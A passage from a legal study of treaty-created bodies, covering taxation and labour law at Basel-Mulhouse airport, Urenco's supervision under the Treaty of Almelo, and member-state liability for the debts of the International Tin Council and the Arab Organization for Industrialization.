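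Schröer thought Drück had missed this distinction in writing about Eurochemic. Drück held that Belgian safety rules applied through the subsidiary-law clause, and so wanted to apply them only as far as they suited the company's purpose. This would have let the company, whose plant handled plutonium, contest safety rules whenever they interfered with reprocessing.

### Audits, strikes and staff rules

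Schröer's two main examples, the airport and the institute, show how much depends on how subjects are divided. Both bodies have their own rules on financial control. He regarded these rules as complete, so the French rules on auditing public bodies did not apply. The clause borrowing French law gave France no authority, so French auditors could not use it to claim a power of inspection either.

The institute's 1962 staff regulations cover employment in great detail, including the freedom to join a union, but do not mention strikes. Schröer treated strikes as a separate subject that the regulations had left open. Because he considered the staff public servants, he applied the French rules for civil servants, which grant a right to strike. The institute's employees therefore had a clearer right to strike than staff at other international organisations, whose right was uncertain.

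The strike example is less convincing than the audit example. One could equally argue that such detailed regulations, which deal with unions, covered labour relations completely and left out strikes deliberately. Schröer conceded that it was often doubtful whether the rules covered a subject completely or left part of it open.

The staff regulations raised another problem. The convention required the board to issue them, but rules made under a treaty normally rank below it. If the convention had incorporated French law, French civil-service law had the same rank as the convention and overrode almost everything in the regulations.

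Schröer's solution relied on an obscure phrase in the institute's clause, which lists "actes conclus" (roughly, acts concluded for the institute's work) ahead of local law. The German version has "concluded agreements", which would exclude decisions of the board. But the French text was the original, and the German side had translated it alone and made other mistakes, such as turning a payroll tax on the employer into a tax on employees' wages. Schröer therefore read the phrase as including the board's regulations. On this reading, the convention and its annexes came first, then the institute's own rules, and then French law.

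Only this order makes the regulations workable, though the drafters could have stated it plainly. Schröer pointed to the protocol on a Council of Europe resettlement fund, which expressly included the fund's regulations among the rules governing it.

### Guggenheim's objection

The Swiss international lawyer Paul Guggenheim had taken a narrower view in a 1955 legal opinion on the airport. He argued that none of France's law on its own public establishments could apply to the airport, because the airport was not a French public establishment. He thought there was generally no need even to ask whether the convention had left a gap on such matters. He made this argument to show that the airport was not subject to French financial control.

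Schröer agreed about financial control but thought the argument went too far. The clause applied French law in general, with no exception for the law on public establishments, and not every rule from that field threatened the airport's international status. If the airport's texts did not cover an internal matter, he would borrow the rule from the type of French body closest to the airport in its tasks and structure.

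He added that Guggenheim's reasoning would also rule out French law for the institute's staff, since they too had an international status. He countered it with a 1953 decision in which the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal applied French law to an international official. That decision supports him less than he suggested, because the tribunal applied French law "by analogy" and noted that both sides seemed to accept it. His argument from the wording of the clause is stronger. Drück and a Council of Europe memorandum of 1956 also favoured applying French administrative law to the airport where its nature and purpose allowed.

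The two lawyers also disagreed about the role of French courts. Guggenheim thought the airport was subject to them because it ran a business in France. Schröer denied that the clause gave them any jurisdiction over the institute. Under the staff regulations, employment disputes went to French courts, but he doubted that they could hear even these, because he thought national judges had no competence over the public law of an international body. He recommended that the institute set up its own arbitral tribunal or join another organisation's.

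### Sixty-five years without corporation tax

On Schröer's reasoning, the airport and the companies on its site owed French taxes unless the two states had agreed to exempt them. For decades, most of them did not pay these taxes.

Until 2017, the airport and most companies in the Swiss sector maintained that they owed France no tax. They cited Article 14 of the convention's second annex, which provides that the two governments will agree on how French taxes apply to the airport, to airlines and to contractors building for the airport. The governments concluded this agreement only that year.

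The governments settled only particular tax questions. In 1950 and again in 1957, they capped Switzerland's share of the airport's tax costs for five years. In 1957 they also agreed that France would not tax the airport more heavily than French airports. In 1962 they gave airlines that moved to the airport, or expanded there, a five-year exemption from the local business tax. EuroAirport's *Convention franco suisse 1949* (2020), a collection of the airport's legal texts, also lists arrangements on turnover tax and value added tax (VAT) from 1965, 2002 and 2003.

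The airport paid no corporation tax until 2015, although its profits after 2010 often exceeded 20 million euros a year. Some companies in the Swiss sector declared their airport profits in Switzerland, and others probably paid tax on them in neither country. Companies had good reason to choose the Swiss sector, where Fuchs reported 4,900 jobs in 2016, compared with fewer than 1,500 in the French sector.

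French tax officials told the Senate that they had struggled to get information from the companies, and that the tax treaty with Switzerland had been little help before it was amended in 2009. Capo-Canellas thought the officials had also held back because the subject was politically sensitive.

### The ruling of 2009

This arrangement ended with a case about the Swiss airline Crossair, later Swiss International Air Lines. Crossair also maintained aircraft and trained pilots for other companies in the Swiss sector, and France taxed its profits from this work for five years in the 1990s. The airline, supported by the Swiss federal and cantonal authorities, argued that France could not tax it until the two governments had concluded the agreement promised in Article 14.

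The argument had some merit, since the governments would have had little reason to promise an agreement on how French taxes applied if they had expected the ordinary rules to apply in full. But a promise to negotiate exemptions does not itself grant any, and Article 6 requires any departure from French law to be express. The notes of 1962 had also restated that companies in the Swiss sector were in principle liable to French corporation tax.

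On 31 July 2009 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against the airline. It held that French tax law applied throughout the site unless an agreement in force expressly provided otherwise, and that no such agreement existed. The customs checks carried out by Swiss officials in the sector made no difference, because the whole airport was on French territory.

Schröer's analysis would predict this result, but the court did not need his theory because Article 6 already made French law the rule. The ruling also did not test his view that the clause in Article 1 imports law as it stood on a fixed date. France was applying its tax law to its own territory, so the current version applied.

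Companies soon began to comply. France collected about 32 times as much corporation tax from the Swiss sector in 2016 as in 2010, according to Capo-Canellas.

In 2013 France went further and tried to apply all its aviation taxes to flights under Swiss rights, which the airport estimated would cost airlines or their passengers 14 million euros. Jean-Luc Reitzer, the local member of the National Assembly, recalled "generalised panic" over the government's demand that companies pay French taxes. Companies threatened to stop investing and move to Geneva or Zurich. Reitzer blamed the government of the day, whereas Fuchs blamed the 2009 ruling.

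Both states wanted a settlement. France could not keep openly tolerating unpaid taxes, but three quarters of the airport's workers lived in France. Switzerland wanted legal certainty for its companies and an airport that remained attractive, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland and France sign agreement to ensure attractive future for EuroAirport Basel* (2017). Switzerland was also under international pressure over tax secrecy.

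### Who levies which tax

The two governments signed the tax agreement in Paris on 23 March 2017, and it entered into force on 28 December. The Swiss government's *Switzerland and France give go-ahead to implementation of EuroAirport agreement* (2017) announced that the new regime would apply from the start of 2018. The text of the agreement, the Swiss government's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse et le Gouvernement de la République* (2017), divides the taxes as follows.

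| Who pays | Tax | Who levies it |
|---|---|---|
| The airport | Corporation tax | France, which shares the revenue with Switzerland |
| Airlines flying under Swiss rights | A charge per departing passenger, instead of the French civil aviation tax | France |
| Companies in the Swiss sector | Tax on profits | France |
| Companies in the Swiss sector | VAT | Switzerland |
| Qualifying companies in the Swiss sector | Tax on capital, instead of French local business tax and payroll levies | The canton of Basel-Stadt |

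The agreement did not change the airport's own VAT and local taxes, which it already paid to France. Companies in the French sector had never disputed that they owed French taxes.

The first 3.2 million euros of the airport's corporation tax go each year to the French region, department and municipalities around it. France and Switzerland split the rest equally, which limits what France gains at Switzerland's expense without exempting the airport from tax. If this rule were applied to the 2016 bill of 6.9 million euros, the local authorities would receive 3.2 million and each state 1.85 million. From 2015 to 2017, a simpler rule gave Switzerland half of the whole bill.

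The local authorities took most of the risk. The 3.2 million euros they receive replace the local business taxes they can no longer collect from qualifying companies in the Swiss sector. The amount roughly matches what those companies paid in 2015 and 2016, when many were probably not paying all they owed. It rises with inflation but not with new investment at the airport, and it shrinks if the airport's tax bill falls below 3.2 million. Capo-Canellas defended the deal by arguing that a guaranteed amount was better than revenue that had existed largely in theory.

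To qualify for the capital tax, a company must be resident in Switzerland and do work connected with aviation or necessary to the airport. Companies already in the sector in January 2016 do not have to prove this. If Switzerland stops taxing companies' capital at the airport, France can levy its local taxes again, which prevents companies from going back to paying neither tax.

The passenger charge covers only what French civil aviation authorities spend on the airport, about 6 million euros a year. In 2017 the charge was 1.73 euros, compared with 4.48 euros in ordinary civil aviation tax for a flight within Europe. The agreement does not deal with France's separate solidarity tax on air tickets, which had not been collected on flights under Swiss rights either.

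France needed permission from the Council of the European Union to settle the VAT question with Switzerland, because EU law required it to apply its own VAT on its territory. The standard rate in 2017 was 20 per cent in France and 8 per cent in Switzerland. The Council gave its permission in February 2017.

Either state can end the agreement by giving at least six months' notice before the end of a calendar year, or suspend it for a serious reason such as public health. Under the 2009 ruling, French tax law would then apply in full again, subject to the general tax treaty between the two countries. France would therefore have the stronger position in any renegotiation.

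### Swiss employment contracts on French soil

Article 6 covers labour law as well as tax, but practice at the airport differed from it early on. In the 1960s, the airport told Schröer that it employed French staff under French labour law and Swiss staff under Swiss law, with some rules of its own. Companies in the Swiss sector have used Swiss labour law since the airport opened, according to the Canton of Basel-Stadt's *Euroairport Mediation Centre for the Swiss Sector*.

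France and Switzerland accepted the companies' practice in a framework agreement of 22 March 2012, the *Accord de méthode relatif au régime applicable aux entreprises du secteur suisse*. It covers companies in the Swiss sector and in the part of the airport that the two sectors share, but not airlines. Employers and staff may agree their own working hours within the limits of EU law. Before collective dismissals, an employer must consult staff on how to avoid job losses and find other work for those dismissed. If an individual dispute cannot be settled amicably, the two states provide joint mediation.

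The agreement is based on the claim that Swiss practice protects employees as well overall as French law does. Part of the evidence is high pay. Where a contract provides no severance pay, the agreement assumes that the salary already includes an equivalent for the compensation due on dismissal.

The agreement also emphasises that the companies have "closer links" with Switzerland. This matters because, under EU rules, an employee who usually works in France normally keeps the protection of French labour law even if the contract chooses Swiss law, unless the contract is more closely connected with Switzerland. EuroAirport's *Nachtrag zum Arbeitsvertrag* (2020), a model amendment for existing contracts, accordingly records that employer and employee have jointly chosen Swiss law.

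The labour agreement has a weaker legal basis than the tax agreement. The convention's annex called for a tax agreement, but Article 6 allows exceptions to French law only in the convention and its annexes, and the 2012 labour agreement is in neither. The canton acknowledges that mediation does not prevent an employee from going to court. If one did, a French judge would have to decide whether the employee's contract was more closely connected to Switzerland than to France, and might apply French rules on working time or dismissal if it was not.

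## URENCO: ordinary companies under treaty supervision

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. On 4 March 1970 the governments behind it, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to promote joint companies for this work. They left the companies under ordinary national law and set up a committee of governments to supervise them. They also granted no tax exemptions, which avoided the problem France and Switzerland had at Basel-Mulhouse Airport, where they took almost seventy years to settle which taxes applied.

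Most reactors need uranium with more of the isotope U-235 than natural uranium contains. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in U-235. A plant repeats the process in many centrifuges. The same machines can make material for a bomb if the process goes on long enough, so the three governments cared more about controlling the technology than about giving the company privileges.

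The treaty took effect on 19 July 1971, according to the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Urenco became an English private limited company six weeks later. It counts as a treaty company because the governments had to approve its founding documents, but no clause places its statutes above English law.

### What the Joint Committee decides

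Each of the three governments has one representative and one vote on the Joint Committee, which takes all its decisions unanimously. Its consent is required for:

- the safeguards, meaning the inspections and records used to check that nobody diverts material to weapons
- the rules for classifying and protecting secret information
- transfers of centrifuge information outside the three countries, and licences to use it there
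- exports of equipment or materials from the three countries
- the sites of major installations
- the founding documents of the joint companies, who takes part in them, and any change to either
- research programmes that the governments fund jointly

The committee also had to approve the main contracts with major financial implications while the companies built their first 350 tonnes a year of enrichment capacity, measured in separative work. The government told the House of Commons that this capacity would be split between Capenhurst in England and Almelo (Hansard (1969)).

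If a power company in Brazil wants enriched uranium, Urenco negotiates the price and delivery dates, but the export needs the consent of all three governments. The committee has no part in day-to-day operations, according to Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025*.

The governments also agreed not to use centrifuges commercially outside the joint companies. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the companies, which have four months to accept. In return, the companies must do their best to fill every order from the three countries. They must fill an order if the customer's government, or firms in that country, will supply any missing finance.

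The treaty requires the companies to carry out the committee's directives, but this duty is weaker than it sounds. In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's 2013 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Financiën*, the minister explained that the treaty imposes no direct obligations on Urenco or its shareholders. English courts do not enforce a treaty against a company unless Parliament has made it part of English law.

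In practice the governments relied on their shareholdings. Britain and the Netherlands together held two thirds of Urenco's shares, appointed most of the board and could block any decision of the general meeting. The Dutch minister called this "positive control", and it meant the two governments could make sure Urenco followed the committee's decisions.

Disputes between the governments go first to the committee, then to negotiation and finally to arbitration. But any government can prevent arbitration by objecting on security grounds, so the most serious disputes about centrifuges might never reach it. Since 1981 a government has been able to leave the treaty on one year's notice, but its duties on secrecy and peaceful use continue until the governments agree on a replacement.

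### Secret information and the Khan leak

The three countries kept their own classification systems and agreed which grades correspond. If Germany sends a secret drawing to the Netherlands, the drawing keeps its German grade and receives the matching Dutch one, which the Dutch authorities cannot lower without German consent. It travels by diplomatic bag or another secure route that the national security agencies have agreed on. A Dutch engineer who visits a restricted area at Capenhurst needs Dutch security clearance and written accreditation, which the Dutch security agency sends in advance.

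Each country protects the information under its own rules, which must meet an agreed minimum. The committee can demand reports from the national agencies, but it has no inspectors of its own. If secrets leak, only the country where the leak happened can investigate and prosecute.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exposed the weakness of this arrangement within a few years. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for a Dutch engineering firm, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He gained access to centrifuge designs, some of them German, and took what he learned to Pakistan, which used it to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

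The treaty was in force throughout Khan's time at the firm. It set strict rules for visitors from the partner countries but left the Netherlands to vet a subcontractor's staff. An international company with its own immunities would also have had to vet its staff, so the leak is not an argument for that legal form. But cooperation had brought German designs to the Netherlands, so they could leak from there as well.

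In 2005 the governments signed a treaty with France that set stricter rules for centrifuge technology. People now need both a clearance and a specific reason to see information graded confidential or higher. Citizens of other countries cannot see it unless all four governments agree, a rule that would have excluded Khan. The treaty does not mention him and came thirty years after he left, so it is hard to know how far his case prompted the change. Dutch law also treats jobs at Urenco as positions of trust.

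### An ordinary company in court and at the tax office

The Treaty of Almelo gives Urenco no immunity from suit or execution and no exemption from tax or labour law. A supplier with an unpaid bill could sue Urenco in an English court and, if it won, have Urenco's bank account seized.

Urenco's tax charge for 2025 was 90.1 million euros, or 26.6 per cent of its profit before tax. The treaty has no rule for sharing tax revenue among the partners, whereas France and Switzerland share it at their airport. The Urenco partners probably need such a rule less, because each of the three founding countries has an enrichment plant on its territory and can tax the company that runs it.

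The shares are still divided into three equal parts. The British and Dutch governments each own a third through holding companies, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE own the last third between them. The German government therefore owns no shares, but it has a veto on the Joint Committee. Each of the three shareholders appoints two directors, and together they unanimously choose another, whom the board elects as chair. The board also elects two executives.

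English law requires Urenco's directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. Urenco also voluntarily follows much of the British governance code for listed companies. It cannot follow the code's rules on independent directors, because its shareholders appoint the directors.

Ordinary regulation has dealt with the cost of closing a plant, a problem that Eurochemic's founders neglected. Urenco's operating licences oblige it to dismantle its plants, and regulators in some countries require it to set money aside. At the end of 2025 its American trust fund held 658.4 million euros. The Dutch fund held only 16.2 million because Urenco set it up only in March 2025, more than fifty years after its own founding.

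### Three more treaties

Urenco could not take its centrifuges to other countries under the Treaty of Almelo alone. The original partners therefore concluded further treaties with the United States and France.

| Treaty | In force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, 1970 | July 1971 | Urenco and its plants in the three founding countries |
| Washington, 1992 | February 1995 | Urenco's plant in New Mexico |
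| Cardiff, 2005 | July 2006 | A centrifuge company owned jointly with a French partner |
| Paris, 2011 | January 2012 | Any further American plants that use the joint company's centrifuges |

Urenco needed an agreement between governments before it could apply for a licence for the American plant, because the application contained secret information. The UK government (1990) published the agreement that allowed the information to go to the United States. The Treaty of Washington then let a joint venture under American law build and run the plant. The treaty text, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), limits the technology and the uranium to "peaceful, non-explosive" purposes.

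American secrecy law might also have kept Urenco from seeing results from its own plant, because it can classify data produced at an enrichment plant as "Restricted Data". The treaty therefore gives Urenco and the three European governments access to the data under an agreed procedure. The plant began operating on 2 June 2010, according to the Dutch government, almost eighteen years after the treaty was signed.

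France became involved because Areva, its state-controlled nuclear company, wanted to replace an old enrichment plant that did not use centrifuges. Areva bought half of Urenco's centrifuge business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which is also a British company. ETC develops and makes centrifuges for both owners. Orano, Areva's successor in this business, now holds the French half.

The treaty that made this possible, the *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), created a second committee, on which France has a vote. This committee also decides unanimously, and it must approve any change in ETC's control. Owning shares in ETC gives no right to see its secrets. France had to place plants using the centrifuges under international inspection and promise that they would not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

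The deal needed the European Commission's approval under competition law as well as the governments' agreement. The Commission required Urenco and its French partner to remain competitors in selling enrichment services. They share a centrifuge supplier but may not use it to exchange commercially sensitive information about their enrichment business.

The 2011 treaty, published by the UK government as *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012), allowed both companies to build further American plants with ETC's centrifuges. The New Mexico plant remained under the 1992 treaty. The partners have therefore kept the companies themselves simple, but this has required several overlapping treaties.

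### Why the owners could not sell

After Germany decided to give up nuclear power, E.ON and RWE began to consider selling their shares. Britain announced in April 2013 that it wanted to sell too. According to the UK government's *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer*, the state should sell assets when owning them serves no policy objective.

The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that the Netherlands had wanted to keep the existing owners for security reasons. But if the other owners sold, it would be a minority shareholder among private companies and would lose the control it had shared with Britain. Buying more shares would have cost too much. In May 2013 the Dutch cabinet therefore decided to sell as well, provided that the sale protected non-proliferation, nuclear safety and the supply of enriched uranium (Dutch government, *Government wishes to sell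 shares in Urenco*, 2013). A joint sale would also bring a better price, because a buyer would pay more for control of the whole company.

The British view that ownership served no policy objective is hard to reconcile with the Dutch minister's explanation of how the treaty worked. The shares were what allowed the governments to make Urenco obey the committee. Before selling, the governments wanted new powers that would do the same job:

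- to enforce the committee's decisions against the company
- to approve directors, and dismiss them if they endangered security
- to approve shareholders and the size of their stakes, and take away their votes
- to check contracts for selling enriched uranium
- to approve the sale of important parts of the business
- to obtain the information they needed for supervision

These powers would have needed new legislation, and the three governments took until the summer of 2016 to agree on it. Germany accepted only on condition that Urenco's new structure ruled out a stock exchange listing. The structure also needed every shareholder's consent. According to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2016), E.ON and RWE refused on 13 October, mainly because they wanted the option of a listing.

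The Dutch government had planned to prepare a private sale and a listing at the same time, so that competition would push up the price. Germany's condition ruled out one of these options. Without the German companies' consent, the minister could not send the bill to parliament. By then the Netherlands had already put its sale on hold, as its finance minister had told parliament in February 2016. Britain, E.ON and RWE still wanted to sell, but all three are still shareholders. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked whether the state should look into buying more shares instead.

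### What ordinary law gains and costs

The main advantage of Urenco's design is that its lenders, suppliers and employees deal with a familiar kind of company. English law has long-established answers to questions such as what happens when shareholders get too little notice of a meeting, a question that could have caused serious trouble at Saarlor. The governments also had no immunities to negotiate, so they did not need a separate tribunal for claims against the company.

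Urenco can borrow on ordinary terms as well. It raised 494.2 million euros from a bond issue in June 2025, and both its credit ratings are investment grade, although Standard & Poor's lowered its rating that year from A- to BBB+. The Treaty of Almelo contains no state guarantee like the one covering the railways' debts to Eurofima. Urenco's legal form only partly explains its ability to borrow. It also has orders worth about 21.3 billion euros, and some lenders may expect its government owners to help in a crisis.

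This simplicity leaves the partners dependent on British legislation. Parliament can change the company law or tax that applies to Urenco without asking the Netherlands or Germany, whereas Switzerland gave up that power over the Bank for International Settlements. The Joint Committee could not order Britain to reverse such a change, because Britain has a veto there. The plants in other countries are less exposed because local law governs them.

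Unanimity protects the technology, since any one government can stop a risky export, but it also makes the arrangement hard to reform. In 2016 the governments agreed on a plan to change the company's structure, which had taken three years to negotiate. The change also needed the shareholders' agreement, and private owners blocked it.

The committee cannot veto everything a partner might do with the technology. In June 2026 the Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Britain had asked Urenco to support British plans to produce reactor fuel for defence purposes (Berendsen, 2026, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). When the partners founded the company, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and Urenco was bound to cooperate.

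The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), this does not stop the Capenhurst plant from making highly enriched uranium for naval reactors. The Dutch government considered Britain's request for Urenco's help compatible with international law and thought Britain's plans would contribute to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. But by Berendsen's account of the founding terms, Urenco would have had to help even if the Dutch government had disagreed.

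## When a jointly owned body cannot pay: the Tin Council and the Arab Organization for Industrialization

The owners of the Moselle company wrote off what it owed them, and the governments behind Eurochemic paid to save it from bankruptcy. In the 1980s two other bodies created by treaty left outsiders with unpaid claims, and their member states refused to pay. The International Tin Council was an international organisation that traded tin in London and had no share capital. The Arab Organization for Industrialization was an arms manufacturer that belonged to four states. Neither founding treaty had a rule on whether the members must pay the body's debts to outsiders.

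### How the Tin Council ran out of money

Governments created the Council under a 1954 treaty to keep the price of tin stable, and replaced it with a new treaty five times. By 1985 the Council's members were the European Economic Community and 23 tin-producing and tin-consuming states. Its manager kept a buffer stock of tin. If the market price fell to an agreed floor, the manager had to buy tin until the price recovered or the money ran out, unless the Council decided otherwise.

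The first treaty gave the Council no power to borrow. The second allowed borrowing but provided that consuming countries would have no obligation for loans secured on the tin. The sixth treaty, which applied in 1985, allowed borrowing without that protection. The members paid for 30,000 tonnes of tin, and the Council could borrow to buy another 20,000, with the tin as security and government guarantees if necessary. The tin was poor security because a fall in its price reduced its value to lenders just when the Council needed more money.

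The Tin Council announced on 24 October 1985 that it could not meet its obligations, according to *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), the House of Lords judgment that decided most of the later claims. It owed many millions of pounds to metal brokers and banks. The broker J. H. Rayner won an arbitration award of about £16 million against it, Maclaine Watson won about £6 million, and Amalgamated Metal Trading won about £5 million. Lord Templeman, one of the judges, put the members' own losses at up to £500 million.

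The treaty's rules for closing the buffer stock assumed that something would be left over. The manager would sell tin, repay the loans and return the rest to the members. If the Council could not pay its staff, it could ask the members for more money, but the treaty had no such rule for debts to brokers and banks.

The Council was immune from suit in Britain, except in actions to enforce an arbitration award. The brokers could therefore win against the Council, but they could not collect. Five of the six banks that went to court had lent without an arbitration clause, so they could not even pursue the Council. Both groups turned to the member states.

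### Why the creditors lost

The House of Lords was then Britain's highest court. On 26 October 1989 all five judges ruled against the creditors.

The creditors first argued that the Council was only a name under which the members traded. Parliament had never formally incorporated it, and a government order of 1972 gave it only "the legal capacities of a body corporate". The judges replied that there had to be a legal person to use those capacities. The member states could already sign contracts and own land, so they did not need the order for themselves.

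A separate legal person can still have members who are liable for its debts. In Scotland, for example, a partnership is a legal person, but creditors can also claim from the partners. The Tin Council's creditors argued that it was such a body. Lord Oliver, who gave the fullest judgment, agreed that Parliament could have created one, but found nothing in the 1972 order that did so. In English law, only the parties to a contract are liable on it, and the Council alone had signed these contracts.

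The creditors had a better argument in international law, that states which create a trading body by treaty guarantee its debts unless the treaty clearly excludes this. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Nourse had agreed and would have made the members pay the brokers. Lord Oliver found the argument attractive at first, but rejected it for two reasons. Parliament had not made the tin treaty part of English law, so English courts could not enforce it. He also found no settled rule of international law to apply. The writers who supported such a rule had mostly published after the Council's collapse, and had left unclear whether members would pay only after a default and how they would divide the debt.

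Lord Templeman also objected on practical grounds that the creditors could have collected everything from Britain, the host state, which could not have used its courts to make the other members contribute. Britain would have had to negotiate with them after paying.

Lord Oliver's first reason has severe consequences for creditors. He accepted that, without an act of Parliament, creditors could not have enforced even an express treaty promise to pay all the Council's debts in an English court.

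The creditors also argued that the Council was the members' agent, which would have made the members the real buyers of the tin. This argument again depended on the unenforceable treaty. It also conflicted with the same court's 1897 decision that a company does not trade as its owners' agent just because they control it. In the London Metal Exchange's standard contract, the brokers and the Council were "principals", meaning that each acted for itself.

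Maclaine Watson also tried to get money from the members indirectly, by asking for a court-appointed receiver to collect any money they owed the Council. It argued that the Council had traded at its members' request and so had a right to recover its losses from them, which a receiver could enforce. The broker alleged that the members had let the Council buy far more than the permitted 50,000 tonnes and had ignored warnings of disaster. The Council's lawyer conceded that these allegations, if true, might support an arguable claim. The judges still refused to appoint a receiver, because any such claim would rest on the treaty.

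Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". In 1944 a minister had assured Parliament that an international organisation would not leave British contractors without redress. Lord Griffiths wanted the governments to pay in proportion to their contributions to the buffer stock, and said this would have to happen through diplomacy.

The member states settled with the creditors in 1990 for less than the creditors had claimed. They may have had legal as well as diplomatic reasons to settle, since the judgment did not cover every claim. Some creditors argued that the members had authorised false assurances that the Council could pay. Higgins (1995) reported in *The legal consequences for member states of the non-fulfilment by international organizations* that a lower court had held that the members could be liable for this if creditors proved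 fraud, subject to the states' own immunity.

### An arms company that three owners abandoned

Egypt, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates created the Arab Organization for Industrialization by treaty in 1975. It had legal personality, and the members' national laws did not apply to it. The organisation agreed with the British manufacturer Westland to produce helicopters. Ministers of the four states had already signed a memorandum with the British government that guaranteed the organisation's commitments.

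The project collapsed after Egypt made peace with Israel. In 1979 the other three states declared the organisation liquidated, while Egypt passed laws to keep it going. In *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organisation for Industrialisation* (ICLR, 1995), an English court had to consider whether Egypt's version was still the same body. Any company with no national law behind it risks this uncertainty. If the owners of a Belgian company disagree about whether it still exists, Belgian law can settle the question.

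Westland claimed damages in arbitration from the organisation and from all four states. The states objected that they had not signed the arbitration clause, but in an award of 5 March 1984 the arbitrators held that it bound them. A commentary on the award, *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organization for Industrialization* (2016), calls this the first case about whether states could be responsible for the wrongful acts of an international organisation.

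The arbitrators thought that whether the clause bound the states was "exactly the same" question as whether the states were liable for the organisation's obligations. They set aside the issue of legal personality and found no answer in the founding documents. They applied what they considered a general rule, that those who engage in economic transactions are liable for the resulting obligations. Since the states had not excluded their liability, anyone who contracted with the organisation could "legitimately count on" it. The arbitrators suggested that the states might have to pay only if the organisation defaulted.

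Higgins, a British international lawyer, found this reasoning circular because the arbitrators compared the organisation to a partnership, whose members are normally liable, and so assumed what they had to prove. They also assumed that the states had engaged in the transactions, although the organisation had signed the contracts. Her criticism is convincing, though the states' guarantee to Britain gave Westland a stronger case than the general rule did. Westland was not a party to it and probably could not have enforced it directly, but the guarantee was good evidence that the states meant to back the organisation.

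Egypt challenged the award in Switzerland. On 19 July 1988 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court partly reversed it, because the organisation was a separate legal person and its signature did not bind its members. *Arab Organization for Industrialization and others v Westland Helicopters Ltd* (2016), a commentary on the judgment, credits the ruling with establishing the view that membership alone does not make states responsible for an organisation's acts. Arbitrators have since applied the ruling to companies owned by a single state. In a case described in Global Arbitration News' *Swiss Supreme Court confirms high barrier* (2020), they relied on it to reject claims against Libya over a contract that a Libyan state-owned entity had signed.

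The Swiss court decided only who had agreed to arbitrate, not who owed Westland money. The difference may be small for a creditor, because without arbitration Westland would have had to sue Egypt in a national court, where Egypt could have claimed immunity.

### Who should pay when the treaty is silent

Lawyers had disagreed for decades before the Tin Council failed about whether the members of a body created by treaty are liable for its debts. H.-T. Adam, who published a study of such bodies in 1965, started from the rule that a company's own law determines its members' liability. According to Seidl-Hohenveldern's summary, Adam regarded the founding treaty and general international law as the "national law" of such a body. International law has no equivalent of the national statutes that limit shareholders' liability. On this reasoning, the members are jointly and severally liable unless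 the treaty limits their liability, so a creditor can claim the whole debt from any one of them.

Henry Schermers, a Dutch specialist in international organisations, went further in 1980. He thought that states could not exclude their liability at all, because only national law could create a company with limited liability, but in his view each member would pay only in proportion to its budget contributions. Higgins objected that Schermers cited no authority for this and that many treaties do exclude liability.

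Ibrahim Shihata answered that the lack of a rule limiting liability does not prove that liability is unlimited. He would examine the treaty and the circumstances for what the states had intended and how far they had made this known to outsiders. He would allow an exception if the company was really an organ of one state.

Seidl-Hohenveldern expected that Shihata's method would usually favour the states, except in the rare cases where national law makes a company's owners liable. More broadly, he believed that states cannot escape their duties by giving a task to a joint enterprise, so they share responsibility for what it does. He applied this view to commercial enterprises, and accepted that a body with some governmental functions counted as an international organisation instead.

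The theories lead to different results in the two cases.

| Theory | Tin Council | Arab Organization for Industrialization |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Each member owes the whole debt | Each member owes the whole debt |
| Schermers | Each member owes a share | Each member owes a share |
| Shihata | Members probably owe nothing | Members probably owe the debt |
| Seidl-Hohenveldern | Members owe the debt only if the Council was a commercial enterprise | Members owe the debt if making arms counts as commercial |

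Adam's theory is the most favorable to creditors, but it assumes that limited liability is a privilege that only a special rule can grant. It is equally reasonable to start, as the English judges did, from the principle that nobody owes another person's debts. Adam was also less certain than the summary suggests. Both sides in the tin litigation relied on his book, and Lord Justice Nourse found it inconclusive.

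Seidl-Hohenveldern's theory requires a line between commercial and governmental work, which is difficult to draw for the Tin Council. The Council traded tin, but it could also restrict its members' exports, which no ordinary trader can do. The Court of Appeal refused to treat the Council as a different kind of legal person from the United Nations just because the Council traded.

Shihata's approach is the most convincing of the four because it considers what creditors could have known. The tin treaty fixed the members' contributions, and any guarantees they gave were promises to the Council. Brokers could read these terms and had signed contracts with the Council as principal. The removal of the old protection for consuming countries slightly favours the creditors. In the Arab case, the four states had expressly told the British government that they would support the organisation, but Westland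 would have had to show that it knew of this and relied on it.

### What international lawyers agreed later

Higgins did the preparatory work for *The Legal Consequences for Member States of the Non-fulfilment by International Organizations* (1995), a resolution of the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers. According to the resolution, no general rule makes states liable for an organisation's debts merely because they are members. They can be liable if the organisation's rules provide for it, if they have given an undertaking, or if the organisation acted as their agent. General principles, such as the ban on abusing rights, can also make them liable.

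Under these rules, the Tin Council's members would not be liable for its debts merely because they were members. Creditors could still try to prove that the members committed an abuse by letting the Council trade its way into insolvency. Westland could rely on the four states' guarantee, since the resolution does not specify to whom a state must give its undertaking.

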